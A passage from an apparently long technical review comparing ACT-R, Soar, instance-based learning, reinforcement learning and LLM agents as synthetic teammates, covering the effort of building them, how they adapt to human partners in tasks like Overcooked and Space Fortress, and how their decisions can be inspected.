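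The researchers first gave the pilots general knowledge about teamwork, so that a team could carry on after losing a member or recognise that its goal was unachievable. This helped until events made the pilots' orders obsolete. The pilots reacted to the present situation and did not represent their later actions, so they could not tell when new information had ruined the plan. The researchers then added a synthetic commander that could plan, and soon found that it also had to monitor and repair its plans during the mission. Even this commander once watched a neighbouring company fly towards an enemy unit and gave no warning, because it could not reason about another group's plans, an ability the researchers had to add next.

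Much of the original work was reused. The helicopter pilot agents built on the fighter pilot agents, and they kept flying the missions under the new commander agents. But knowledge about working with others, which a teammate needs most, did not transfer. Hill and colleagues describe about four years of work on the helicopters and their commanders. The difficulty at each stage was discovering what was missing, which nobody could do until the agents failed in a demonstration.

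### Why one laboratory changed methods

Ustun, whose laboratory at the University of Southern California moved from Sigma to multi-agent reinforcement learning, calls it "highly impractical" to program realistic behaviour entirely through rules. *Adaptive Synthetic Characters for Military Training* (Ustun, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) argues in more detail that designers would need rules for every task, environment and possible interaction, and that even the best characters made this way are brittle.

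The helicopter project fits this description well. But the laboratory has not published a comparison of the hours needed to build the same character each way, so its move is evidence of what experienced builders prefer but doesn't measure how much effort they save. The change was also gradual. In 2021 the laboratory still planned to add Sigma to the learned agents later, so that prior knowledge such as military doctrine could guide them.

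RL first required a simulator that runs much faster than real time, and Ustun and colleagues judged most existing military simulations inadequate. They used RIDE, a simulation environment that their institute was developing on a commercial game engine, with terrain copied from real military bases. They also needed Shiva, a software framework that runs the learning algorithms and connects them to a simulator.

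With these in place, training could be quick. In one experiment, an agent learned to take cover from an enemy in 500,000 steps, which took 15 minutes with nine copies training at once. The agent earned 5 points for reaching a safe position and lost 1/5000 of a point for each action. The designer has to set this penalty so that it encourages speed but still leaves safety worth reaching. At 1/5000, an agent that needed 500 actions would finish with 4.9 points, and one that needed 50 with 4.99. With a penalty of 1/50, those 500 actions would have lost the agent 10 points, twice the reward for reaching safety, and an agent far from cover might have done better to stay where it was.

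In a new layout, the trained agent found the best cover every time, as did a scripted agent that had access to the complete layout. However, the task was simple, because the trained agent received every object already labelled as an enemy, a wall or cover, and it had no partner.

A second experiment pitted two learned agents against a team of three in a room. The learned agents earned rewards for eliminating opponents and for each teammate who survived. They won consistently after 60,000 games, and after 75,000 they won without losing either agent. They also discovered and used two safe positions behind barricades without being told that these were safe.

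The opposing team in this experiment followed a fixed script, entering the room one by one and taking up set positions. The learned agents may just have found the best response to that script. Ustun and colleagues had military experts help write the opposing side's behaviour for a more realistic scouting mission. People therefore still had to write rules for the opponents, even though the laboratory had stopped writing them for the characters it wanted to train. Training a synthetic teammate raises the same problem, because its practice partners have to be good stand-ins for people.

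### Putting structure back in

As the scenarios grew, the laboratory reintroduced knowledge in other forms. It is difficult to write one reward that covers both what a team should achieve and what each member should do. Liu, Ustun and Kumar (2024), in *Leveraging Organizational Hierarchy to Simplify Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by organizing the team like a military chain of command. One network acts as the commander and learns to pursue the team's main goal, while others act as subordinates with their own goals. The commander guides the subordinates through soft constraints, without dictating every move. This made learning more efficient in preliminary experiments. The designer no longer has to balance all the goals in a single reward, but has to decide who commands whom and which goals belong at each level.

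The other problem was movement, because an agent that chooses each small step and turn must make a very long series of decisions before it learns whether its route was good. Koresh, Ustun and colleagues, in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Experiments in Unity through Waypoint Utilization*, instead had software generate waypoints on the map, so the agent only has to choose where to go next. Ustun reports that this reduced computing and helped team members with different roles learn better policies.

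In *Learning to Take Cover with Navigation-Based Waypoints via Reinforcement Learning*, Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2023) had earlier applied waypoints to taking cover from up to three enemies. Waypoints raised the success rate and made the agents more general. Adding an image to the agent's inputs improved performance further but lengthened the training. Waypoints reduce the computing needed, but the designer has to decide in advance which places are worth going to, and the agent can't discover a hiding place that isn't among them.

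### The bill for a learned teammate

Research on Overcooked supplies figures for the expenses that are specific to teammates.

| Expense | Reported examples |
|---|---|
| Simulator | RIDE and Shiva for the military characters; an existing game for Overcooked |
| Reward | 20 points for a soup, plus smaller rewards for three preparatory steps |
| Computing | 15 minutes to learn to take cover; about a day and 3 billion steps for an Overcooked agent |
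| Practice partners | 30 in one version of Fictitious Co-Play |
| Recordings of people | None for many methods; three to five games per kitchen to make test partners |
| Tests with people | 30 to 73 participants per study |

The decade of work and the day of computing measure different things. The decade includes all the labour on the ACT-R pilot, whereas the day leaves out the work of building the simulator, choosing the reward and discarding failed training runs. The tasks also differ greatly. An Overcooked agent has six actions and needs no English, while the ACT-R pilot had to read and write messages and operate a cockpit.

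The effort needed to move a learned teammate to a new task depends on how much that task differs from the old one. Zhang and colleagues showed that an agent that has practised in many kitchens can play in a new one with no further work. But its weights would be of no use in a cockpit, because the policy's inputs are a grid of pots and plates and its outputs are a cook's movements. For that job, the designer could keep the training software but would need a new simulator, a new reward and new practice partners.

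An LLM teammate is the easiest to move to a new task, since a developer could turn a pilot into a photographer by rewriting the prompt and connecting the camera controls. The first version therefore takes little work, but testing whether it does the job reliably still takes a lot, as it does for the other two kinds.

### Language models that write the rules

If writing and revising rules is the laborious part of building a cognitive model, an LLM might do it. There is little evidence so far that LLMs can do this for ACT-R. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* tested ChatGPT on a model that only starts counting, adds one and stops, with six attempts at translating it in each direction. The initial rate of syntax errors was 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R, and all the translations worked after two rounds of correction.

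Those corrections depended on human experts, who diagnosed each fault, described it to the model and checked that the new version still did the same task in the same way. The hardest faults came from differences between the architectures. For example, Soar automatically opens a subgoal when it gets stuck, but an ACT-R model needs explicit productions to do this.

The 72% figure may count something other than failed attempts, since no whole number of attempts out of six gives that percentage. The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which are far behind current models, so it is weak evidence of what LLMs can do now. It is even weaker evidence about an agent with 2,400 rules, because the counting model had only a handful.

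Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, removed the human from the loop. Their system writes Soar rules from a description in plain English:

1. An LLM reads the description along with reference material on Soar and drafts a set of rules.
2. Soar runs the rules immediately, which exposes any that are invalid or don't solve the problem.
3. A second LLM studies the record of the run and suggests improvements.
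4. The first LLM revises the rules, and the system saves the best sets as examples for later attempts.

More than 86% of the attempts succeeded. The rules took an average of 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles, about a thousandth of what the comparison methods needed. With the right feedback, smaller language models did better than larger ones.

All the tests used one type of puzzle, in which an agent measures out an amount of water using jugs of different sizes, such as one litre using jugs of five and three litres. The puzzle is a standard example in Soar's tutorials, and the reference material included tutorial rules for it, such as how to fill a jug. The collection of examples also started from a complete working solution. Yuan and colleagues therefore showed that LLMs can adapt and greatly improve existing Soar rules without human help. Writing rules for a job that nobody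 has modelled before is harder. The puzzle also involves no partner, so the tests did not cover misunderstandings between teammates.

The strongest evidence that explicit behaviour has become quick to write comes from outside cognitive architectures. In two hours, Chirra and colleagues' coding agents wrote Overcooked programs that worked better with unfamiliar partners than earlier RL agents did. These programs are ordinary code without ACT-R's memory or timing, but they weaken one reason for the move from Sigma to RL. Ustun's laboratory objected to rules partly because writing them by hand was slow and very expensive, and an LLM can now write and revise a program in an afternoon. The laboratory also objected that no designer can foresee every interaction. That applies to coding agents too, although they can test and revise far more often than a human programmer.

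### Where the work goes

In all these cases, people's work shifts from writing down knowledge to defining success and checking whether the agent achieves it. NL2GenSym could work without people because a computer can check whether a jug holds one litre. No check that simple can determine whether a synthetic pilot asked for a waypoint at a good moment, or whether its mistakes resemble a person's. Even in software, where automatic tests are routine, Du and colleagues found that many of CooperBench's tasks were faulty.

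Testing a synthetic teammate with simple software partners is convenient but can be misleading. The ACT-R pilot scored far better with such partners than it later did with people. A coding agent that built the pilot and judged its progress with the same partners would not have seen the problem either. Better simulated partners would help, but somebody has to compare them with real people first.

Tests with people are also slow, even if an LLM can write the next version quickly. To evaluate one revised synthetic drone pilot as thoroughly as the original, researchers would need 20 new volunteers and more than 33 hours of missions, plus time to train the volunteers.

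## Adapting to the same partner over repeated interaction

A synthetic pilot can adapt within an episode, across episodes or across tasks. An episode is one mission or game, from its start to the next reset. The pilot can adapt to a navigator who has gone quiet within an episode by asking for the next waypoint. It can adapt across episodes with the same navigator by starting the next mission already expecting to ask, and across tasks by applying what it learned in a new aircraft or another role. An agent may manage one of these and fail at another, because different parts of it have to change.

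| Agent | Within an episode | Across episodes with one partner | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R or IBL agent | Activations, utilities, new chunks or instances | The same, if the software saves them | Only the chunks and productions that still apply |
| RL agent with fixed weights | The state of its recurrent layer | Nothing, unless the software carries that state over | Nothing |
| RL agent still training | The recurrent state, and the weights after each batch | The weights | The weights, at the risk of losing old skills |
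| LLM agent with text memory | The text in its prompt | Its notes | Its notes, plus a new prompt |

Every event changes an ACT-R or IBL agent's utilities and activations. Because the agent's equations do not distinguish between episodes, these changes last into the next mission unless the software clears them. An RL agent with fixed weights can change only the hidden state of its recurrent layer, which designers usually reset between episodes.

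An RL agent that is still training can also change its weights, but slowly. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained kitchen agents in batches of 72,000 steps. A game in their smaller kitchen lasts 40 steps, or 40 seconds for a human player, so collecting one batch with one person would take 1,800 games, or 20 hours of play. Smaller batches would give faster but noisier updates. Training on a new partner or task can also overwrite what the agent learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

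A note such as "this navigator forgets to send waypoints" can affect an LLM agent's next message and may still be useful in another job.

### A partner who stops delivering

Suppose an agent in a kitchen can wait for its partner to bring onions or fetch them itself. Waiting is worth 10 if the partner delivers and 0 if not, and fetching is always worth 5. The partner has always delivered but now stops.

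An ACT-R agent has one production for each option, and its production for waiting starts with a utility of 10. At the default learning rate of 0.2, four failures in a row lower that utility to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. The agent switches to fetching after the fourth failure, when the utility is below 5. Because ACT-R's choices are noisy, the agent may switch a little sooner or later.

A fixed policy can use its recurrent layer to track what type of partner it has. Suppose it trained with reliable partners, who fail 10% of the time, and unreliable ones, who fail 80% of the time. It starts 90% sure that this partner is reliable. If b is its belief that the partner is reliable, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a failure:

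b′ = 0.1b / (0.1b + 0.8(1 − b))

A well-trained neural network would behave much as if it calculated this, although it doesn't do so explicitly. The expected value of waiting is then 10 × (0.9b + 0.2(1 − b)).

| Failures in a row | ACT-R utility of waiting | Chance that the ACT-R agent waits again | Fixed policy's belief that the partner is reliable | Fixed policy's value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
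| 0 | 10 | over 99% | 90% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 8 | over 99% | 53% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 94% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 56% | 2% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 14% | under 1% | 2.0 |

The fixed policy switches after two failures because it learned in training what kinds of partner exist. This becomes a weakness when the partner is of another kind. Suppose the partner now delivers 55% of the time, so waiting is worth 5.5. Each failure divides the odds that the partner is reliable by 8, while each delivery multiplies them by only 4.5. Over many rounds, the policy comes to assign a probability near 1 to the partner being unreliable, so it values waiting at 2 and keeps fetching. If an ACT-R agent kept waiting, its utility for waiting would fluctuate around the correct 5.5, because its learning rule assumes nothing about partner types.

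The ACT-R agent has more trouble if the partner starts delivering again. ACT-R updates only the production that fires, so the utility of waiting stays at 4.1 while the agent fetches. One successful wait would raise it to 5.3, but the agent has only a 14% chance of waiting on each occasion, so it would take about seven occasions on average to try. The fixed policy can update its belief just by seeing the onions arrive, and would go back to waiting after four deliveries.

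The longer a partner has been reliable, the more failures it takes for an IBL agent to switch away from waiting. Suppose the partner delivered ten times, at ten-second intervals, and then began to fail at the same pace. With the usual decay of 0.5 and noise of 0.25, and leaving out the random part of each activation, the value of waiting is still 6.3 after four failures and drops below 5 after the fifth, when the agent switches. After twenty deliveries, the switch takes nine failures. A night's break would reverse the switch, because small differences in the memories' age hardly matter once they are all old. Ten deliveries would again outweigh five failures, and the agent would value waiting at about 8.8.

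An LLM agent might switch after a single failure, or ask the partner what happened. No equation gives the number in advance.

All these agents need an alternative to switch to. If the ACT-R designer never wrote a production for fetching onions, the utility of waiting can fall to zero and the agent will still wait, because nothing else matches. It also can't learn from details that its chunks have no slot for. A better representation can reduce this problem. In *The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen, Huss and colleagues attached to each action the conditions it requires and the results it should produce. Their model of a complex aviation task captured how learning makes people more flexible on similar problems and more robust to unexpected events. But someone still has to choose which conditions and results the agent can represent.

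### Instance-based learning against deep RL

*Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) compares the two approaches most directly. Two agents on a 16-by-16 grid must find an object, stand on either side of it and carry it to one of two drop zones. The object moves only if both agents choose the same direction. The agents can't communicate, and they share a reward on delivery. Since both are learning at once, each has a partner whose behaviour keeps changing.

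The rewards in the drop zones can be random, so a low reward might be bad luck. Nguyen and colleagues gave IBL and deep RL agents the same three ways of coping with this uncertainty. Greedy agents explore at random, but less over time. Hysteretic agents also learn much more from good surprises than from bad ones. Lenient agents ignore many bad results early on, when the partner is probably still experimenting. Each kind of team completed 30 runs of 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the team delivered to the zone with the higher average reward, listing IBL before deep RL.

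| Better zone pays | Other zone pays | Greedy | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 always | 1 (60% of the time) or 0.4 | 80% / 21% | 16% / 10% | 29% / 33% |
| 0.8 always | 7 (10%) or 0.06 | 94% / 81% | 31% / 82% | 84% / 74% |
| 4 (80%) or 0 | 3 always | 48% / 17% | 64% / 24% | 57% / 24% |
| 32 (10%) or 0 | 3 always | 2% / 4% | 29% / 2% | 4% / 2% |

The best IBL version beat the best deep RL version in every scenario, and IBL won nine of the twelve matched comparisons. But the best IBL version changed from greedy to hysteretic when the better zone became the risky one, so a designer would not know in advance which to use.

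The measure also makes a small mistake look like a complete failure. In all four scenarios, the worse zone's average reward is at least 94% of the better zone's, yet a team that always delivered to the worse zone would score zero. The number of steps is more convincing evidence of coordination. In successful episodes of the first scenario, greedy IBL teams took 322 steps on average, while the fastest deep RL teams took 604.

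Two features of the design limit what can be concluded about cognitive models. The deep RL agents had not settled on good behaviour after 1,000 episodes, so the experiment shows that IBL learns faster, but not that it ends up performing better. The IBL agents also relied heavily on RL, because they stored estimates from temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each step from the value of the next, instead of the rewards themselves. In *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024) wanted an IBL model that resembled people in a gridworld, and they chose a different version from the one that beat deep RL. They gave every step on a path equal credit for the final outcome, because earlier research had found that this closely matched human performance.

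The optimism that helps two beginners could hurt a settled team. The hysteretic IBL agents used a learning rate of 0.5 when an outcome was better than expected and 0.01 when it was worse. If the ACT-R cook updated its utility at these rates, it would need 69 failures in a row before it stopped waiting for onions.

The transport experiment involved no people, although Nguyen and colleagues expect their agents to adapt well to human partners. Such an agent would benefit from predicting what its partner will do next time. Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez tested this ability by giving models a person's earlier games in a 10-by-10 maze and asking them to predict the person's path in the next game. Mistral 7B, a small language model, predicted better than both the larger Llama-3 70B and an IBL model. The IBL model better captured how people explore when they know little, including their tendency to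 settle for a nearby target instead of looking for the best one. The two language models had the advantage of a task description, but both are far behind current language models.

### Space Fortress

ACT-R models, people and deep RL agents have all learned Space Fortress, a game that psychologists developed in the 1980s to study how people acquire skills. The player flies a frictionless ship and shoots at a fortress. The first ten hits must be more than 250 milliseconds apart, or the count goes back to zero. After the tenth, only two shots less than 250 milliseconds apart will destroy the fortress. The player then has to return to slow shooting.

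*Challenges of Context and Time in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Hope and Sycara, 2018) compares 117 people, who each played 20 three-minute games, with three deep RL algorithms that each trained for 45 million steps. At 30 steps a second, that is about 417 hours of play for each algorithm, compared with one hour for each person. In one version of the game the ship aims itself, and in the other the player has to aim. The table includes only PPO, the most successful algorithm.

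| Average score | Ship aims itself | Player aims |
|---|---|---|
| People, all 20 games | 1,810 | −169 |
| People, last 5 games | 1,989 | 216 |
| PPO, original rewards | −2,502 | −5,269 |
| PPO, added reward for every hit | −1,294 | −1,435 |
| PPO, rewards that mark the change of strategy | 2,510 | 2,356 |

With the original rewards, none of the algorithms destroyed a fortress. PPO learned to stop shooting, because it lost points immediately for each missile. Rewarding every hit taught it to shoot but not when to change speed. Agarwal and colleagues then rewarded only the hits that brought the fortress closer to being vulnerable, and added a bonus for destroying it. With these rewards, PPO clearly outscored the average person under the original scoring.

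*Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) reports as interesting that people did worse than the agents, even though only the people had been told the rules. But the new rewards gave PPO much of the same information. People had read that they must change speed after the tenth hit, and PPO's reward for hits stopped at exactly that point. Both needed help from someone who already understood the game, but people needed far less practice to use it.

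Agarwal and colleagues credit the earlier ACT-R models with learning from very little play, but note that these models relied on hand-made features and extensive knowledge of the game. An ACT-R teammate could likewise adapt to a partner in a few missions if its designer had anticipated what might vary.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how a PPO agent that had mastered the 250-millisecond rule adapted when they continued its training with other intervals. At 400 and 600 milliseconds, its old skill gave it a head start, but it soon stopped improving and ended with a much lower score than it had under the original rule. This may reflect the network more than RL, because the version tested had no recurrent layer and saw only the last four frames, or little more than a tenth of a second of play. Gianferrara, Betts and Anderson (2021), in *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, studied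 how people transfer their timing skills when another simple video game changes speed, and whether ACT-R could account for the transfer with a new module that tunes control settings.

Dimov, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Teamwork in a Dynamic Task*, had people learn to fly and to coordinate at the same time in a two-player version of the game. *An Integrated Model of Collaborative Skill Acquisition*, published in *Cognitive Science* in 2023, reports that most players settled into increasingly consistent roles even though they could not communicate. An ACT-R model that learned its role by reinforcement and anticipated events by extrapolating the motion of objects reproduced the course of their learning. This is good evidence that ACT-R can describe how two people adapt to each other, but a model that fits human data may still be a poor partner for a person.

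### Adapting to a person during a game

TALENTS is an RL agent that tries to work out its partner's strategy during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) explains how its developers built it:

1. They recorded games between many simulated partners and trained a network to compress a stretch of play into a few numbers that help to predict the player's next actions.
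2. They sorted these compressed descriptions into clusters, each of which represents a strategy.
3. They trained the agent with partners generated from each cluster, and told it which cluster its partner came from.
4. In a real game, the software uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action. It gives more weight to clusters that predict well, and the agent plays the response it learned for the leading one.

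The weights need protection against too much certainty. In the kitchen example, the fixed policy started 90% sure that its partner was reliable. If it had updated that belief after each of ten deliveries, the odds would have reached about 30 million to one, and it would have needed nine failures to switch to fetching. TALENTS avoids this with an algorithm called fixed share, which redistributes a little of the weight after every step:

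new weight = (1 − α) × weight + α/K

K is the number of clusters and α is the fraction to redistribute. With two types of partner and an α of 0.05, the policy would assign one type a probability of only about 97% after ten deliveries. One failure would lower this to 78% and a second to 31%, so the policy would switch after two failures.

The developers tested this by switching to a different simulated partner halfway through a game. Without redistribution, the agent failed to recognise the new partner and scored lower in the second half.

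In a study of 119 people, each person played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent trained directly on a population of partners. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both. People also rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the agent trained on the population. But the three agents differed in more than their ability to adapt, and nobody changed partners during a round, so the study doesn't show how much of the higher score came from adaptation. It also doesn't show whether TALENTS would improve over several games, because each person played with each agent only once.

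*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent, TALENTS, can adapt only to partners who behave like those in its training data. Its mathematical guarantee only limits how much worse the agent can be at predicting its partner than the best sequence of known strategies would be. If no known strategy fits the partner, the closest one may still lead the agent to respond wrongly. In one kitchen, where the partners had to pass things to each other, TALENTS did worse with simulated partners than the agent trained directly on a population, whichever of three populations the developers used. They suspect that TALENTS had trained with too many incompetent partners to become good at the task.

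### Training with partners that adapt

People also adapt to the agent, which most of the partners it trains with don't do. If each side copies what the other did last time, two cooks who start with different recipes will keep swapping recipes forever. If both wait to see what the other will do, neither starts. An agent can also turn its partner's brief lapse into a habit. If the partner stops delivering onions for a moment and the agent begins to fetch its own, the partner may conclude that the agent no longer needs deliveries.

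Two adaptive agents trained together can develop private conventions, so joint training does not solve the problem. Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. Even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together.

Their alternative, NestRL, trains agents in levels. The kitchen offers three salads, each needing one ingredient from each side of a divider. The lowest-level partners are hand-written programs that each make only one salad. The next-level agents learn to work with these programs, mostly by waiting to see which salad their partner is making and then following. These followers are then frozen and used as partners to train the final agent. Because the followers wait, the final agent learns to lead. It committed to a recipe first in 80% of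 games.

Biswas and colleagues trained six network designs both ways and tested them with new followers, to separate the effect of the training from that of the network. All six did better after practice with followers. PACE, an earlier method that learns to identify its partner, rose from 56% to 83%, and NestRL's own network rose from 63% to 82%. The new followers came from the same training process, which favours agents that practised with followers, but the test shows that the benefit doesn't depend on one design.

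Two of the designs differ only in whether they keep their memory, a recurrent state, from one game to the next. The one that kept it did worse when the training partners were stubborn (35% against 50%) but better when they were followers (92% against 70%). Keeping memory between games therefore helps only if training teaches the agent to use it well.

In a larger kitchen, each partner could make only two of six salads, and the agent had to discover which. NestRL succeeded in 77% of games, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs, although here they had practised only with stubborn partners. NestRL learned to pick up an ingredient and watch the reaction. A partner that could use the ingredient usually responded within 12 steps, compared with 29 for one that couldn't. The ingredient suited the partner 87% of the time, compared with a third for a random choice, probably because the agent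 remembered earlier games with the same partner. When the agent guessed wrong and then switched to a suitable ingredient, it succeeded in only 21% of games.

### NestRL with people and an LLM in the same kitchen

Twenty-five people each played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE. Their teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Over the five games of a round, the success rate rose with NestRL but stayed roughly level with PACE, and these trends differed significantly (p = .008). People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive.

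This is some of the best evidence that an RL agent with fixed weights can form a better partnership with a person over several games. The person was learning too, so the rise doesn't measure the agent's learning alone. But people had as much practice with PACE and did not improve in the same way. The PACE agent in this comparison had trained only with stubborn partners. In simulation, PACE did as well as NestRL once it had practised with followers, so the difference is probably due more to the training partners than to the network. The five 40-second games also gave each person little more than three minutes with one partner, far less than the five 40-minute missions that crews flew with the ACT-R pilot.

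Biswas and colleagues also tested an LLM agent built on GPT-6.1 in the kitchen. Before each game, the software gave it a summary of what both cooks had done in the earlier games of the round. The agent worked perfectly with stubborn partners. It succeeded in 89% of games with followers that could make any salad, slightly more than NestRL, but in only 33% with followers that could make just some of the salads.

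That average doesn't show how much the LLM agent improved, from 16% success in first games to 46% in fifth games. The summaries evidently helped it work out what its partner could do. It had to do this by reasoning from one game to the next, while NestRL had already learned how to probe a partner. The LLM's memory was cleared before each round, so the experiment doesn't show how far it would have improved with a longer partnership. The LLM agent also didn't play with people.

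### What stays with the human partner

No training method can prepare an agent for every way a person might adapt. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that, in games where partners must coordinate repeatedly, every learning algorithm has some adaptive partners with whom it can't be guaranteed to cooperate. NestRL avoids this problem by assuming that people reason about their partner in a limited number of steps, though Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people are sometimes irrational and may adapt in other ways.

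They also prove that nested training can't create private conventions if the hand-written partners have none, partners stay frozen during training, and each new agent finds the best possible response to all of them. Real training doesn't fully meet the last condition, so tests with unfamiliar partners are better evidence. Six designs trained in levels lost between 5 and 28 percentage points when they moved from familiar partners to new ones, while agents that had trained together lost 81 points.

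Resetting an agent's memory between missions does not undo the navigator's habits. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) argues that designers can usually change how people and AI work together faster than they can reverse the effects of that work on people's skills and conventions. He cites a field experiment in which students did better while they had a conventional GPT-4 assistant, but later did worse without it than students who had never used one. A version that gave guidance designed with teachers largely avoided this harm.

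A crew could likewise get used to a pilot that never volunteers information and keep asking for updates after a more talkative pilot replaces it. The new pilot would then look worse than it is. Biswas and colleagues varied the order in which people met the two agents, which spreads such effects evenly across the agents but doesn't remove them. To find out how a partnership develops over weeks, researchers would need separate crews that each work with only one kind of pilot from the start.

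## What can be inspected in each kind of agent, and whether it helps

After several missions, a navigator can often guess what a synthetic pilot will do next without knowing how the pilot works, but an instructor who wants to know why it flew past a target has to look inside it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, draw on a theory that divides a team's awareness into three levels: noticing relevant information, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. They judge that explanations of an AI system directly support understanding, but support anticipation only in limited ways. A method of inspection can therefore help a designer find out why an agent acted without helping the agent's partner predict what it will do.

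### A trace from an ACT-R pilot

ACT-R software can print a trace, a timed record of what the buffers held and which productions fired. Suppose the synthetic pilot has reached waypoint G with the same two memories of its navigator as in the earlier example: getting the next waypoint unprompted and, more recently, having to ask. If it recalls having to ask, one production for asking and another for waiting both match. If it recalls the unprompted message, only waiting matches. An invented trace might look like this:

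| Time (seconds) | Event | Numbers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | The goal buffer holds "at G, next waypoint unknown". One production matches: "recall what the navigator does". | – |
| 0.050 | The production fires and requests a memory. | "Sent it unprompted": activation −0.55, or −0.90 with noise. "Had to be asked": −0.80, or −0.70 with noise. |
| 0.309 | "Had to be asked" arrives in the retrieval buffer. Two productions match. | "Ask": utility 1.4, or 1.1 with noise. "Wait": 0, or 0.3 with noise. |
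| 0.359 | "Ask" fires, and the manual module starts typing. | – |

The designer can see from the trace that the pilot asked because it recalled the lapse, and that it recalled the lapse only because noise reversed the order of the two memories. Without noise, it would have waited. The trace also helps with the repair. Lowering the utility of asking would make the pilot ask less often, even when the navigator really had gone quiet. For steadier behaviour, the designer should reduce the noise in memory instead.

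The same numbers are less useful to the partner. Before the retrieval, the pilot had about a 32% chance of recalling the lapse and, if it did, a 94% chance of asking. Ignoring the chance that it recalls neither memory, it would ask about 30% of the time. A navigator who knew every number in the model would therefore have predicted that the pilot would wait, and would have been wrong this time.

Productions can read only the buffers, which the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* compares to scratch pads, so a complete record of the buffers contains all the information that any production could have used. This makes some bugs easy to find. *ICCM 15*, a set of online examples, includes a model whose first rule requests a memory but leaves the goal unchanged, so the rule still matches after it fires and keeps firing endlessly. The same rule name then appears repeatedly in the trace. A setting that stops a rule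 from firing twice on the same match fixes the bug.

### Where the trace runs out

ACT-R traces are long. The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) prints one for a model that checks whether it has studied the sentence "The lawyer is in the store". The trace has six lines by 0.050 seconds, when the model has only begun to look for the first word. A synthetic drone pilot with about 2,400 productions, firing one every 50 milliseconds, would fire 48,000 times in a 40-minute mission. Each step would be readable, but the cause of a missed target might be a chunk that the pilot stored half an hour earlier.

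Different learning histories can produce the same utility. Starting from 0, the utility for asking could have reached 1.4 after one outcome worth 7, or after two such outcomes followed by one worth about −3.1. A trace of the present decision is the same in both cases, so the designer needs the whole learning record to find out why the pilot prefers to ask.

An ACT-R model's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its rules. Barik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2013), in *Speed/Accuracy Tradeoff in ACT-R Models of the Concentration Game*, modelled people who played a card-matching game either as fast as possible or with as few mistakes as possible. They captured the difference by changing how the model chooses among matching production rules and by tuning its parameters. Anyone who read only the rules would miss part of why one model is faster and the other more accurate.

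Different settings can also produce the same behaviour. A retrieval takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where F is a scaling constant and A is the memory's activation. If a modeller doubles F and adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to every activation and to the retrieval threshold, every retrieval takes as long as before and succeeds just as often. Likewise, utilities of 1.4 and 0 with a noise setting of 0.5 give the same choice probabilities as utilities of 2.8 and 0 with a setting of 1. Researchers can't distinguish such models using data on response times and choices, so "the memory was weak" may be true of the program without establishing that a person's memory was weak.

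Some of what the trace records comes from the software implementation rather than the theory. *Understanding ACT-R* points out that the literature leaves the connections between chunks partly undefined, including whether a connection always runs both ways and whether a chunk can connect to itself. Programmers have to decide these details when they implement the theory, and their choices affect which memories are retrieved.

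A program's trace can be accurate without showing how a person does the same task. The drone pilot's trace would record that it goes straight to the right part of the alphabet, whereas the model by Klahr, Chase and Lovelace searches from the beginning. Both programs would have accurate traces, but they can't both be right about how people find a letter. This hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs the trace to be true of the pilot.

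### Saliency and how people read it

A neural network has no rules to list, so designers often start by asking which inputs mattered. The simplest saliency map shows how much the score for the chosen action would change if each input changed slightly. In Overcooked, this might be a picture of the kitchen with the most influential squares in bright colours. If the partner's square is bright, the designer learns that the partner's position matters, but not whether the agent is following the partner or keeping out of the way. If the network has a recurrent memory, a map of the current observation also leaves out any information retained from earlier in the game.

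These maps can miss the main cause of an action. Suppose a learned pilot's score for climbing rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the aircraft sinks from its lower limit to 100 feet below it, and then stays at 1. At 200 feet below the limit, a small change in height doesn't affect the score, so height appears irrelevant on the map, even though it is the only reason for the climb. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the effect of a small change in height over the path from the limit down to 200 feet below it. The average is 0.005 per foot, and multiplying by 200 feet gives 1, the full change in the score.

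An accurate score is useful only if people interpret it correctly. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to use five measurements to predict an AI's decisions, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. One group had no explanations. A second saw importance scores, which show how much each measurement mattered. A third saw attribution scores, which also show which way each measurement pushed the decision. After ten practice cases, each person made 18 predictions with their group's type of explanation and 18 without any, then repeated the whole procedure.

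People who could see attribution scores predicted the AI's decisions significantly better than people without explanations. But the software calculates those scores after the AI has decided, and adding them up practically reveals the decision. A navigator needs to know what the pilot will do before the pilot decides, so the tests in which no scores were shown are more relevant to teamwork. In those tests, people who had practised with either kind of score generally predicted better than people who had never seen any, although the differences varied among the three datasets.

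To find out how people used the scores, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built an instance-based learning (IBL) model. Each practice case becomes a memory with a weight of

S = e^(−αd + A)

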